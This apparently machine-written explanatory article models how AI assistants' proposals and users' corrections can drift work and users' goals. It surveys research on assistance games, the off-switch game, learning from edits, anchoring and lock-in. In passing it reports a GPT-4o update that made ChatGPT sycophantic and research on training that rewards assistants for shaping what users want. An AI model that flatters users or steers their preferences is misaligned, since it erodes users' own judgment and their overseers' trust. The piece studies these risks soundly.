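# How repeated corrections steer work between people and AI assistants, and whether assistants shape their users' goals

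## How proposals and corrections form a loop

An AI assistant is a system, usually built on a large language model, that drafts, plans or carries out work at a person's request. Most people use one in rounds. They ask for something, the assistant produces a version, and they correct what they dislike and ask again. Suppose the evaluation officer of a small charity needs a report for her board on whether to renew a job-training scheme. She types a short brief, and the first draft has a warm tone and ends with a list of recommendations she didn't ask for. She strikes out the adjectives, corrects two figures and keeps the recommendations because they look useful. In round six the assistant offers a chart of graduates' wages, and she asks for a second one. In round eleven it suggests a section on growth. By round twenty the report has become a well-made case for expanding the scheme. She approved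 every step, but neither she nor anyone else decided that the report should argue for expansion instead of assessing the scheme.

The officer in this example is the operator, the person who directs the assistant and answers for the work. Developers' documents often use "operator" differently, to mean a company that deploys a model. A proposal is anything the assistant offers for acceptance, such as a draft, a plan, a next step or a set of options. A correction is the operator's edit, refusal or new instruction in response to a proposal. The goal is the outcome the operator wants from the work, in this case a sound basis for the board's vote. A requirement is one checkable condition that the outcome should meet, such as "every figure has a source".

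The split between goals and requirements follows *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026), which defines a goal as a desired outcome plus a set of requirements, each the smallest condition that can be checked on its own. In the paper's example, the outcome is a full day's itinerary for Manhattan, and one requirement is a rest stop after lunch. The paper also describes a case close to the officer's, in which a student develops an essay over twenty turns and types every word, but the assistant supplies the central thesis. An instructor who reads only the finished essay can't tell that the thesis came from the assistant.

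Drift is a change in the work or the goal that happens over many rounds and that no single decision caused. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline, towards a state that would not normally come about without the interaction. Drift in this sense is hard to establish in practice. Reports change between the first draft and the twentieth even when no assistant is involved, so someone has to estimate where the officer would have ended up alone.

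### Four things that can change

Over those twenty rounds, the work, the stated instructions, what the operator wants, and the assistant itself can all change. They change at different speeds, and we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

The work changes every round, within seconds or minutes, and it can go badly wrong even when nothing else changes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on documents from 52 professional fields, pairing every edit with its exact inverse. One pair told the model to split a non-profit's ledger into files by type of expense, then to merge the files back in date order, so a perfect model would return the original ledger. After ten such pairs (twenty edits), the three strongest models had corrupted about a quarter of the content on average, and the average across all 19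 models was about half. The damage built up slowly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 96.8 out of 100 after two edits and 80.9 after twenty. Early scores did not reliably predict later ones. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were within half a point of each other after two edits but almost 16 points apart after twenty.

No person took part in that experiment, so nobody's goals could change. The instructions were fixed in advance, each edit ran in a fresh session, and nobody corrected anything. The experiment is good evidence that small errors compound when an operator does not check the work, but it does not show how much of the damage an attentive operator would catch. The errors were scattered losses, with no sign of a common direction like the one in the charity's report.

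Stated instructions accumulate over the conversation as the operator writes a new one roughly every round. Kim and colleagues track them as a history of requirements that either party can create, revise or delete. They separate direct contributions, where someone states a requirement outright, from indirect influence, where one party's draft, question or visible mistake leads the other to think of a requirement. The officer's request for a second chart is an example of indirect influence. It would appear under her name in a log of the conversation, but she probably would not have made it without seeing the first chart.

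The operator's goals are harder to observe because her instructions state only part of them. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) treats goals as mental representations of desired future states, and draws on psychology to argue that they are partly unspoken, layered and open to revision along the way. It cites a 2008 study by Samuel Bond and colleagues, which found that people asked for their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important. Because goals are layered, one can change without changing the goals it serves. A chart serves the report, the report serves the vote, and the vote serves the trainees, so the officer can change her mind about charts without changing it about trainees. The paper also notes that users frequently arrive without a fully formed intention and work it out during the exchange.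 When a goal differs between round one and round twenty, then, the proposals may have given the operator a new aim or drawn out one she already had, and the transcript can look the same either way. Such changes can also vary in how long they last, from a taste for charts that fades by the evening to a new idea of what the scheme is for that lasts for years.

An assistant is mostly fixed within a single conversation, but less so between conversations than operators tend to think. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues point out that chatbots can carry memory from one conversation to the next and infer preferences from it, so that user and system adapt to each other. Retraining also changes the assistant for everyone, at intervals that vary widely. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that Cursor, the maker of a code editor, took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its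 autocomplete model and collect users' responses for the next training step, when most other providers released a new model every few months. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, gives an interval of as little as five hours for Composer, Cursor's coding assistant, so a programmer may start a day-long task with one version and finish it with another. The users' responses supply the reward, the number that training pushes the system to increase.

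OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts how an update to the GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Users' reactions had thus affected later answers through a second, slower loop. A correction changes the work within minutes, and if the developer also trains on it, it changes what the assistant proposes to other people hours or months later.

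### A small model of the loop

The following arithmetic model helps show how these movements combine. It is this reference's own illustration, using convenient numbers that nobody has measured.

Put the report on a single scale, with 0 for the plain assessment that the officer first wanted and 1 for the pitch. The work stands at x and her goal at g. The letter a marks the assistant's default lean, the direction in which its proposals tend when the instructions leave room. One round consists of three steps:

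p = x + b(a − x)

x′ = p + c(g − p)

g′ = g + s(x′ − g)

First the assistant makes a proposal p, which moves the work a fraction b of the way towards the lean. Then the operator corrects the proposal, closing a fraction c of the gap between it and her goal, which gives the new work x′. Finally, her goal moves a fraction s of the way towards the work she has accepted.

The value of b is large when the request is loose ("improve this section") and small when it is tight ("fix the date in line three"). The value of c depends on the operator's time, skill and attention, and on how easy the fault is to see. The letter s stands for every way finished work changes what a person wants from the next version, including habit, learning, growing fond of a text, and giving up on an idea that never seems to come out right. The model does not separate good reasons for these changes from bad ones.

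If x = g = 0 at the start, a = 1, b = 0.2, c = 0.5, and s = 0 so that the goal stays fixed, the first proposal moves the work to 0.2 and the officer's correction brings it back to 0.1. The next proposal moves it to 0.28, and the correction brings it back to 0.14. The work keeps rising toward 1/6, where each proposal adds 1/6 and each correction removes 1/6. Engineers see the same effect in simple controllers that respond in proportion to the error, where a partial correction against a steady push leaves a steady error. In general, the work settles at a fraction k of the distance from the goal to the lean, with k = (1 − c)b / (c + (1 − c)b). The officer's report therefore ends up slightly warmer than she wanted, and more rounds don't change that.

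If the goal now moves a little, with s = 0.05, it reaches about 0.15 after twenty rounds and the work reaches about 0.28, a change the officer might well not notice. But both now keep moving toward the lean, at 1. The goal stands still only if the corrected work matches it, which requires the proposal to have matched it already, and in a settled state that happens only at 1. Each round the goal covers roughly s times k of the remaining distance, or 0.8 per cent, so it gets halfway there after about 86 rounds.

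Stronger corrections slow this down a great deal. With c = 0.9, the fraction k falls from 1/6 to 1/46, and the halfway point moves from 86 rounds to about 640. Over a single report of twenty rounds, the goal moves by only 0.02. But someone who goes through ten rounds each working day still reaches 640 rounds in about three months, compared with under two weeks for 86. Only a complete correction in every round, c = 1, would hold the goal at 0.

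A pull back to the original goal has a different effect. Write g0 for that original and add a term to the last step:

g′ = g + s(x′ − g) + r(g0 − g)

The letter r stands for anything that returns the operator to her starting point, such as a written brief that she rereads or a colleague who asks what the board actually requested. With r = 0.05 and c back at 0.5, the goal stops at 1/7 and the work at 2/7, where the accepted work shifts the goal as much as the brief shifts it back.

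| Settings (b = 0.2 throughout) | Work settles at | Goal settles at | Goal halfway to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0, c = 0.5 | 1/6 | 0 | never |
| s = 0.05, c = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | about 86 rounds |
| s = 0.05, c = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | about 640 rounds |
| s = 0.05, c = 0.5, r = 0.05 | 2/7 | 1/7 | never |
| s = 0.05, c = 0.9, r = 0.05 | 2/47 | 1/47 | never |
| s = 0.05, c = 0.5, r = 0.01 | 6/11 | 5/11 | never |

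The strength of the corrections affects how fast the goal moves and, only when the pull is present, where it ends up. A weak pull still lets the goal move far, almost half the way at r = 0.01.

The goal equation can be rearranged so that the new goal is a weighted average of the original goal, the current goal and the latest work. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, use the same form for a reader of online news, whose opinion is a weighted average of an initial prejudice, the previous opinion and the position of the latest article. Their recommender picks articles to get clicks, and the reader clicks more on articles that match her opinion. In their simulations, this feedback typically made opinions more extreme, though they call their models of both the reader and the recommender very stylised. *Modelling the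 Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes their framework as one of the first to model the full loop between a user and a recommender. The pull r comes from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of the 1990s, in which people stay partly tied to a fixed point, called a prejudice, while others influence them. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) makes clear that this fixed point need not be the person's first opinion. In office work, it could be a contract or a manager's instructions.

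### What is artificial about it

Real work varies on several scales. A report has a tone, a structure, a set of claims and a length, and an operator who corrects the tone closely may hardly look at the structure. Her c is then near 1 for tone and near 0 for structure, so the structure drifts.

Constant rates are also a simplification. Attention drops over a long session and may recover before a deadline, and proposals usually get smaller as a text nears completion. If s shrinks quickly enough, the goal stops short of 1 even without a pull back to the start. Real projects also end after a limited number of rounds.

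A less obvious assumption is that only accepted work moves the goal. Rossi and colleagues instead assume that a headline shifts the reader's opinion whether or not she clicks on it. The equivalent here is to let the goal move towards the whole proposal p, including the parts the operator then rejects, as it would under anchoring (the pull of a first value or draft on later judgments). The goal then gets halfway to the lean after about 44 rounds with c = 0.5, compared with 86 before, and after about 66 with c = 0.9, compared with 640. Hard correction therefore loses most of its protective value if the proposal has already shifted the operator's goal by the time she corrects it.

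The fixed lean is probably the most consequential simplification. Suppose the assistant's lean also moves 5 per cent of the way towards the accepted work each round, as it might if the assistant remembered past conversations. With s = 0.05, c = 0.5 and no pull to the original goal, work, goal and lean meet at 5/31 (about 0.16). With a fixed lean, work and goal would both reach 1. An assistant that adapts to its operator moves her less far from her original goal, but it may also offer her fewer ideas that are new to her.

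When both sides adapt, the result can be more extreme than a compromise. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a model that produces several candidates in each round, users who tend to choose the one nearest their taste, and a retraining step on the chosen outputs. The users' taste then moves towards the average of what the retrained model produces, at a rate that corresponds to s. When the model trains only on its own chosen outputs, an item with a large enough head start in both the model's output and the users' taste eventually crowds out all the others. Which item wins depends on the starting point. When each round of training also mixes in enough data from a fixed outside source, the system reaches the same end state from every start. The small model above behaves similarly. If the lean is fixed and nothing pulls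 towards the original goal, everything else moves to the lean, so the original goal affects the long-run result only if something keeps reintroducing it.

### Where four views of the loop part ways

Four views of who steers whom compete in the literature, and each of them disputes a different part of these equations.

One view is that corrections keep the operator in charge. On this view, s is small because a draft leads people to revise wording and layout but hardly changes the aims that matter to them. Corrections are strong on the points that matter most, and briefs, colleagues and deadlines keep r reasonably large. If so, the long-run calculation is irrelevant, and the operator faces at worst a small fixed offset.

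Those who think that proposals come to determine the operator's goals estimate that s is well above zero and r is close to zero, at least in long, loosely specified work. They also doubt that c measures control, because an operator mostly corrects what she sees in a draft, and a goal that no draft mentions gets no correction.

The claim that training can reward changing the user concerns a and b, which the small model takes as given. If a developer rewards an assistant for accepted proposals, the reward rises when the proposal and the goal are closer together, whichever of the two has changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that training methods which treat preferences as static can implicitly reward such preference shaping, meaning a change in what a person wants that an AI system causes, whether or not anyone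 intended it. Training would then favour proposals that change people's goals, so it would produce the lean and partly determine s.

Finally, some hold that forming goals together is part of good help. They can grant that s is well above zero but dispute that g0, the original goal, is the right yardstick. Perhaps the officer's first brief was poor and the board did need to hear about growth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget that and order some. The earlier and the later Alice could each claim that her wishes are the ones that count. The researchers compared eight formal rules for deciding such cases and found that every one either allowed influence that people would object to or was so cautious that in many settings the assistant should do nothing. The equations don't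 represent whether the officer endorses the change in her goal, meaning that she approves of it after considering it, so a defender of shared goal-setting would compare the first brief with the final report and ask her.

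## The case that corrections keep the operator in charge

When the charity's evaluation officer strikes the adjectives from her first draft, she also gives the assistant evidence about the report she wants. The case for corrections rests mostly on this evidence. After twenty edits, the assistant can rule out most of what she might have meant, which it could not do after one. An assistant that learns from the edits should need less correcting as the work goes on, even if her original brief was poor.

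In the small model of the loop, work, goal and lean met at about 0.16 when the lean moved 5 per cent of the way towards the accepted work each round. If the lean moves 25 per cent of the way, with the other settings unchanged, they meet at 1/27, or about 0.04. An assistant that learns quickly stops pulling on the operator's goal before the goal has shifted very far.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Stuart Russell, 2016) states this view formally, using a set-up that researchers often call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same score, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value of θ. Because they share a score, the robot gains by learning θ and the human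 gains by revealing it, so nobody has to program teaching or learning as separate aims.

In one of the paper's examples, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that watched her do this would infer that she prefers paperclips, without knowing how slight the preference is, and would make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot can infer that she wants both and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. An edit can work the same way. The officer might rewrite a paragraph that she could have lived with, because the rewrite shows the assistant what tone to use in the other thirty paragraphs.

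The paper also proves that there is always a best joint strategy in which the robot needs only the current state of the world and its current beliefs about θ. Small corrections can therefore add up even if the robot keeps no record of them, because each one changes those beliefs.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same group, explains why such a machine would accept being stopped. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human allow or stop it. Suppose the assistant is considering adding a section on growth to the officer's report. The section is worth 10 if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't, and the assistant puts the chance that she wants it at 0.6. Adding it without asking is worth 2 on average, and dropping the idea is worth 0. If the assistant asks and she always answers correctly, it gets 10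 in six cases out of ten and 0 in the rest, an average of 6. Asking is better only because her answer contains information that the assistant lacks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human's decision, and that it does better whenever it is unsure whether its plan would be good or bad for her. The benefit shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and waiting can leave it worse off if she makes mistakes. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch.

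### From pushing a robot arm to editing a draft

Learning from edits uses Bayes' rule, which adjusts the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicted what happened. Take two hypotheses about the officer, "short report" and "complete report", and start each at 0.5. Under the first she cuts any given paragraph with probability 0.8, and under the second with probability 0.3. (The numbers are invented.) After one cut the probability of "short" is

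0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

Each cut multiplies the odds of "short" by 8/3, so a second cut raises the probability to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. After three cuts, the assistant has inferred a preference that she never wrote down.

Roboticists developed this idea for corrections made by hand. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) pointed out that robots usually treated a push from a person as a disturbance and went back to their old path once the person let go. The researchers instead treated the push as evidence of what the robot should be doing. If someone presses down on an arm that is carrying a coffee mug too high above the table, the robot should stay lower for the rest of the task. Their longer account, *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), reports that people taught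 a robot arm this way and preferred it to one that didn't learn.

It also reports a difficulty that applies to text. People can't push an arm with seven joints so that only one aspect of its motion changes. A shove meant to lower the cup may also tilt it, and a robot that learns from every part of the shove learns something the person didn't intend. Losey and colleagues therefore let the robot update only the feature of the task that the person most probably meant to correct. The officer's cuts are ambiguous in the same way, since deleting a paragraph makes the report shorter, cooler in tone and less detailed. A series of corrections might help to show which of these changes the officer wanted. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) moved toward learning from such series, and away from methods that compare each push only with what the robot had just been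 doing.

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to writing in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference that would explain an edit, stores the description, and retrieves it when a similar document comes up. The operator can read and change these descriptions. Over 200 rounds per task, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31 per cent for summaries and 73 per cent for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing.

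Two simpler methods in the same experiment inferred one general preference from all the edits. On summaries, they increased the amount of editing by 20 and 35 per cent compared with no learning. The user wanted bullet points for encyclopaedia articles and a children's story for news, so a preference learned from one kind of document led to worse summaries of another. For a correction to help, the assistant has to work out which documents it applies to.

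In the experiment, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played the user and followed preferences that the researchers had set in advance. In a small check, three people edited outputs to fit a preference they were given. They left 60 per cent of CIPHER's texts untouched, compared with 77 per cent of texts written with full knowledge of the preference. The experiment is good evidence that a system can recover a stable preference from edits, but it can't show whether an operator's own preference is stable, because all the preferences were assigned.

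Later work examines how to use edits and where to store what the assistant learns from them. A developer can treat an edited text as preferred to the draft, as an example to imitate, or as a sign of how much effort the user spent fixing the draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analysed several learning algorithms and found that none was always best, though a simple combination did best in two domains. In *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2025) write a user's preferences into the model through small local changes. These changes held up better over several turns than instructions in a prompt, but an operator would presumably find them harder to inspect than CIPHER's written notes.

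Developers partly decide how widely an assistant applies a stored preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains two contrasting sets of instructions for an assistant that remembers its user. The first tells the assistant not to force unrelated memories into an answer, while the second tells it to look for a connection every time, even when the question is general. Under the second set, the assistant could easily apply the officer's preferences for board reports to her grant applications.

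### Training assistants to ask

Users can edit a draft only after the assistant has guessed what they want. The assistant could ask first, but common training methods reward each reply by itself, which puts questions at a disadvantage because they don't produce any work yet. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead simulates how the conversation might continue after each possible reply and scores the reply by the average quality of those continuations. Quality combines success at the task, a penalty for length and a rating of how engaging the exchange is. A question that leads to a better document two turns later can therefore score higher than a hasty draft.

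In one simulated exchange, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converts everything to lower case and drops common words, which the user did not request. The user objects, but the final code is still wrong. CollabLLM, the trained model, asks about these choices first, and its code passes the tests. When 201 people wrote documents with different assistants, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent. In a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training, but it also failed to answer 28 per cent of clear questions directly, up from 10 per cent.

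Clarifying questions work only if the operator knows the answer. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers people who don't. Someone who asks for an essay with "a unique tone" may be unable to say which tone until she has seen an emotional version and a distant one and disliked both. The training rewards a model for each requirement that a simulated user discovers and subtracts up to one point for a long reply. The resulting model offers options while the user is vague and narrows them to one draft as the user becomes more specific.

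To build each simulated user, the researchers took a finished text, had a language model list the requirements it met, and arranged these from general to specific. The simulated user can discover only what is on that list, so every gain in training counts as discovery. A real operator has no such list, and the skill the assistant learned in training could give her a requirement she would never have arrived at alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people who start with no direction may build their intentions entirely in the exchange, which gives the assistant more influence over those intentions.

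Their study with 75 people does little to settle the matter. Of those who used DiscoverLLM, 84 per cent rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, against 80 per cent for the untrained model. With about 25 people in each group, the difference is one person. The researchers found a genuine reversal of preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. This is only weak evidence that goals are stable, because the tasks took about 15 minutes on average and goals can drift without reversing. The officer, for example, never reversed a requirement but kept adding new ones that were compatible with those before.

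### What daily users report

People who use assistants every day mostly feel that they are in charge, or at least that they can do more than before. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025, using video diaries, long interviews at home or at work, and follow-up calls. The most common theme was a stronger sense that they could shape their lives. Errors did little to weaken that sense. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation and learned ten hours before the meeting that it had failed to make one. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

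This partly supports the view, because she could take over when she had to. A salesman in the study similarly switched to another chatbot when ChatGPT got stuck. But a third participant, who believed ChatGPT always wrote better than she could, revised work emails with it again and again without gaining much control. Beacock and colleagues found this pattern among people with little confidence in their own judgment.

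The study measures a general feeling of capability, which its authors distinguish from a feeling of control over particular actions. They also warn that some of the gains may be illusory. Google paid for the research and employs several of its authors. The sample consisted of keen users, so it would miss people who had felt pushed around and quit. A person can also feel more capable while working towards a goal that has shifted, and interviews about capability would probably not reveal the shift.

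### When corrections mislead

Everything so far assumes that the operator has a fixed goal and that her corrections reflect it accurately. The second assumption fails more easily than it seems, because leaving text uncorrected also counts as evidence. In the example of the two reports, an operator who wants a short report leaves a paragraph in place 20 per cent of the time, and one who wants a complete report does so 70 per cent of the time. Leaving one paragraph therefore lowers the probability that she wants a short report from 0.5 to 0.22, even if she kept the paragraph only because it was already there.

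The mistake can accumulate. Suppose she does want a short report and cuts 80 per cent of the paragraphs she reads, but reads only half of them. Out of ten paragraphs, she reads five, cuts four and leaves six. An assistant that treats all six as paragraphs she chose to keep now gives "short" a probability of 0.03, so it is almost certain of the wrong goal. Similarly, when a user barely edits a draft, CIPHER stores the preference behind that draft as the right one for that kind of document.

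Defenders of the view reply that the assistant needs a better model of human error. If it knows that she reads only half the paragraphs, the same four cuts and six surviving paragraphs imply a probability of 0.86 that she wants a short report. Each cut counts as much as before, but each paragraph left in counts for less. This reply is strong when the assistant can find out how carefully she reads, but it may not be able to do so from the edits alone. An operator who wants a short report and reads three paragraphs in eight will cut 30 per cent of all the paragraphs, the same share as a careful reader who wants a complete one. The assistant could not tell the two apart from any number of edits. It would have to ask her or have a record of what she looked at.

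Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this reply formal support with a way of solving assistance games that no longer requires the human to act rationally. Their method still assumes that the human knows her own goal completely, so it allows for an officer who skips paragraphs but not for one who left an important objective out of her brief because she hadn't thought of it.

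A different problem arises when learning goes well. In the growth section example, with equal gains and losses, let p be the assistant's confidence that its plan is what she wants. Asking is worth more than acting only if she answers wrongly less often than 1 − p. After one cut, when "short" stands at 0.73, an assistant planning to shorten the report has reason to consult her if she errs less than 27 per cent of the time. After three cuts, she must err less than 5 per cent of the time, so her corrections have reduced its reason to seek another. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a milder kind of error, with most mistakes falling on choices that matter little, but the incentive to ask still shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain.

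The natural remedy is to keep the assistant always somewhat uncertain. One way to do this is to move the probability a tenth of the way back towards 0.5 after every paragraph. The probability of "short" then stays below about 0.92, however many paragraphs the officer cuts. If she changes her mind after twenty cuts, the modified rule favours "complete" once she has left two paragraphs in, whereas the ordinary rule needs sixteen. The drawback is that the assistant never fully learns what an operator wants, even if her wishes stay the same, and will keep checking things that she settled long ago.

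This remedy treats old evidence as possibly out of date, so it gives up the assumption that the goal is fixed. The 2016 definition of the game includes that assumption, since θ is static and a robot can't improve its score by changing it. Once θ can change, someone has to choose between the old goal and the new one, as with Alice and her food orders. A learner that forgets quickly will follow the operator's goal however it changes. If twenty rounds of proposals have led the officer to prefer expansion, her latest edits will favour expansion, and the assistant will interpret them correctly and write her a better pitch.

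## The case that proposals come to set the operator's goals

The officer whose latest edits favour expansion would say that she is getting the report she wants, and her edits are consistent with that. People who think that proposals come to set an operator's goals can accept this and still ask where her preference came from. Their argument doesn't require the assistant to intend anything or the operator to be careless. They assume that people adjust too little from what they are shown, leave faults that aren't worth the effort of fixing, and then treat the work they have accepted as a guide to what they want. In the small model, these habits keep c below 1 and s above zero, and the operator's goals move in the direction of the assistant's default lean.

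### Adjusting too little

The classic evidence for the first habit is an experiment on anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. Participants first watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and said whether the true figure was higher or lower. The median estimate was 25 per cent for the group given 10 and 45 per cent for the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

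The starting numbers were 55 points apart, and the median answers were still 20 points apart. If everyone adjusted by the same fraction, these medians imply that people moved about 64 per cent of the way from the wheel's number to an answer near 34. That would be a c of 0.64, for a starting point that everyone could see was random. It is far more reasonable to be influenced by an assistant's draft, which usually contains some information about how to write the report, so it is hard to tell whether someone is anchoring on the draft or learning from it.

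People can also anchor on a starting point they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw the problem written as 8 × 7 × 6 and so on, and 512 among those who saw it start with 1 × 2 × 3. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently worked out the first few steps and extrapolated too little from their partial results. An officer who writes alone can therefore anchor on her own opening paragraph, or on last year's report. An assistant, however, can show her a complete version before she has formed her own view, and can do so again every round.

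### From an accepted value to a settled preference

The number of African countries in the United Nations is a fact, and being wrong about it doesn't change anyone's aims. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) applied the same technique to what people want. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16.

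Unfamiliarity with the goods can't fully explain such results. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone, so they knew what it was like before they named the payment they would need to hear it again for various lengths of time. Those first asked about a payment of 50 cents demanded about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents demanded about 40.

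Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that people have a range of acceptable values instead of a single one. Someone might be willing to pay from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If she is asked about an arbitrary price of $25 and happens to say yes, that answer becomes a precedent, and she must value a better wine above $25 to be consistent. Her later choices look orderly, although the first one could easily have gone the other way.

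The officer's request for a second chart fits this account. She would have accepted a report with no charts, but keeping the one the assistant offered set a precedent. An assistant that infers preferences from edits would find a stable rule in her later corrections and predict them accurately, but it could not tell that the rule began with its own offer. This weakens the case for corrections in one respect, because even consistent corrections that are good evidence of what an operator wants now are poor evidence that she wanted it before she saw a draft.

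Psychologists have described two further effects that could strengthen such a precedent. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that they have been given an option they turned down. People may then defend that option as their own choice and later come to prefer it. In self-persuasion, people come to hold a view by composing arguments for it. Both effects could influence an officer who approved a paragraph without noticing that its claim had changed, then wrote the covering letter defending it. It is unclear whether either effect is strong enough to matter over twenty rounds of paid work, and an operator, unlike most laboratory participants, can reread an old draft.

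### What isn't worth correcting

Operators may leave a draft alone even if they have no psychological bias at all. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model a user who knows exactly what she wants, knows roughly what the assistant will produce, and weighs the benefit of each correction against the effort. Her ideal text is a point on a line, and the ideals of the whole population form a bell curve. The assistant's default output sits at the middle of the curve. She can convey more about her ideal through prompts, follow-up messages or edits, and the output is then a weighted average of what she conveyed and the default. She chooses the amount of information that minimises

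(distance between output and ideal)² + λ × information conveyed

where λ is the cost of conveying one unit. Or she can do the whole job herself at a fixed cost Γ and get exactly what she wants.

Suppose λ, Γ and the standard deviation of people's ideals all equal 1. The model then splits the population into three groups. Everyone within 0.87 standard deviations of the middle, about 61 per cent of people, accepts the default unchanged. Those more than 1.45 standard deviations away, about 15 per cent, work alone. The remaining 24 per cent correct the assistant part of the way. Someone whose ideal is 0.8 therefore ends up with 0, someone at 1.2 ends up with 0.75 on average, and someone at 1.5 keeps 1.5. As Castro and colleagues point out, the people who give up most have mild preferences, which are too weak to be worth explaining but far enough from the default to be lost.

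At least when everyone uses the assistant, the texts people produce are less varied overall than the texts they wanted to produce, and the loss of variety grows with λ. If the default leans in one direction, the population's output also leans that way. Users remove most of this lean when corrections take little effort. If correcting the assistant and working without it both take a lot of effort, the average output takes on the whole lean. A small lean may draw few complaints in either case, because it brings the default closer to what nearly half of all users want, and their gains roughly offset the losses of the rest.

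Castro and colleagues then simulate what they call a "death spiral", in which each new assistant trains on the previous round's outputs as if these showed what people want. When nobody can opt out, variety drops sharply, recovers slightly as users explain themselves more, and then shrinks with each generation. If it reaches zero, it stays there. The outputs can also gather into a few clusters. A user who takes extra care to describe an unusual taste makes the assistant more confident, but because its picture of the population is distorted, it infers that she belongs to the nearest cluster.

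Users can stop this narrowing by working without the assistant. As the default gets narrower, users with unusual tastes go back to working alone, and their texts enter the training data and broaden the next assistant's model of what people want. Many of them then return to the assistant, and the narrowing starts again. Castro and colleagues prove that when working alone takes finite effort, variety either stays above some minimum or keeps fluctuating.

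The model explains why the work can end up away from what people want, but a critic can fairly say that it doesn't show their goals changing, because it keeps users' ideals fixed. That objection no longer holds if accepted work moves the goal even slightly. Suppose the officer's goal starts at 0, on the scale that runs from plain assessment at 0 to pitch at 1. She accepts anything within 0.1 of her goal and trims anything further away back to that limit. If her goal stays fixed, the report stops at 0.1. If her goal moves 5 per cent of the way towards the accepted report in each round, the goal and the limit both move by 0.005 a round. Her goal reaches 0.1 after twenty rounds and 0.5 after a hundred, even though she never accepts a report more than 0.1 away from what she wants at the time.

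### When each side learns from the other

Two formal models go further by making the assistant's output depend on its users within the loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people estimating the same unknown number. In every round, each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. The assistant combines everyone's current estimates, along with how certain each person is, and sends back the result. Each person then adds the assistant's estimate to her own evidence as if it were independent. Because it already contains her earlier view, she counts that view twice and becomes too certain. In the next round, the assistant takes in her inflated certainty and passes it on to everyone.

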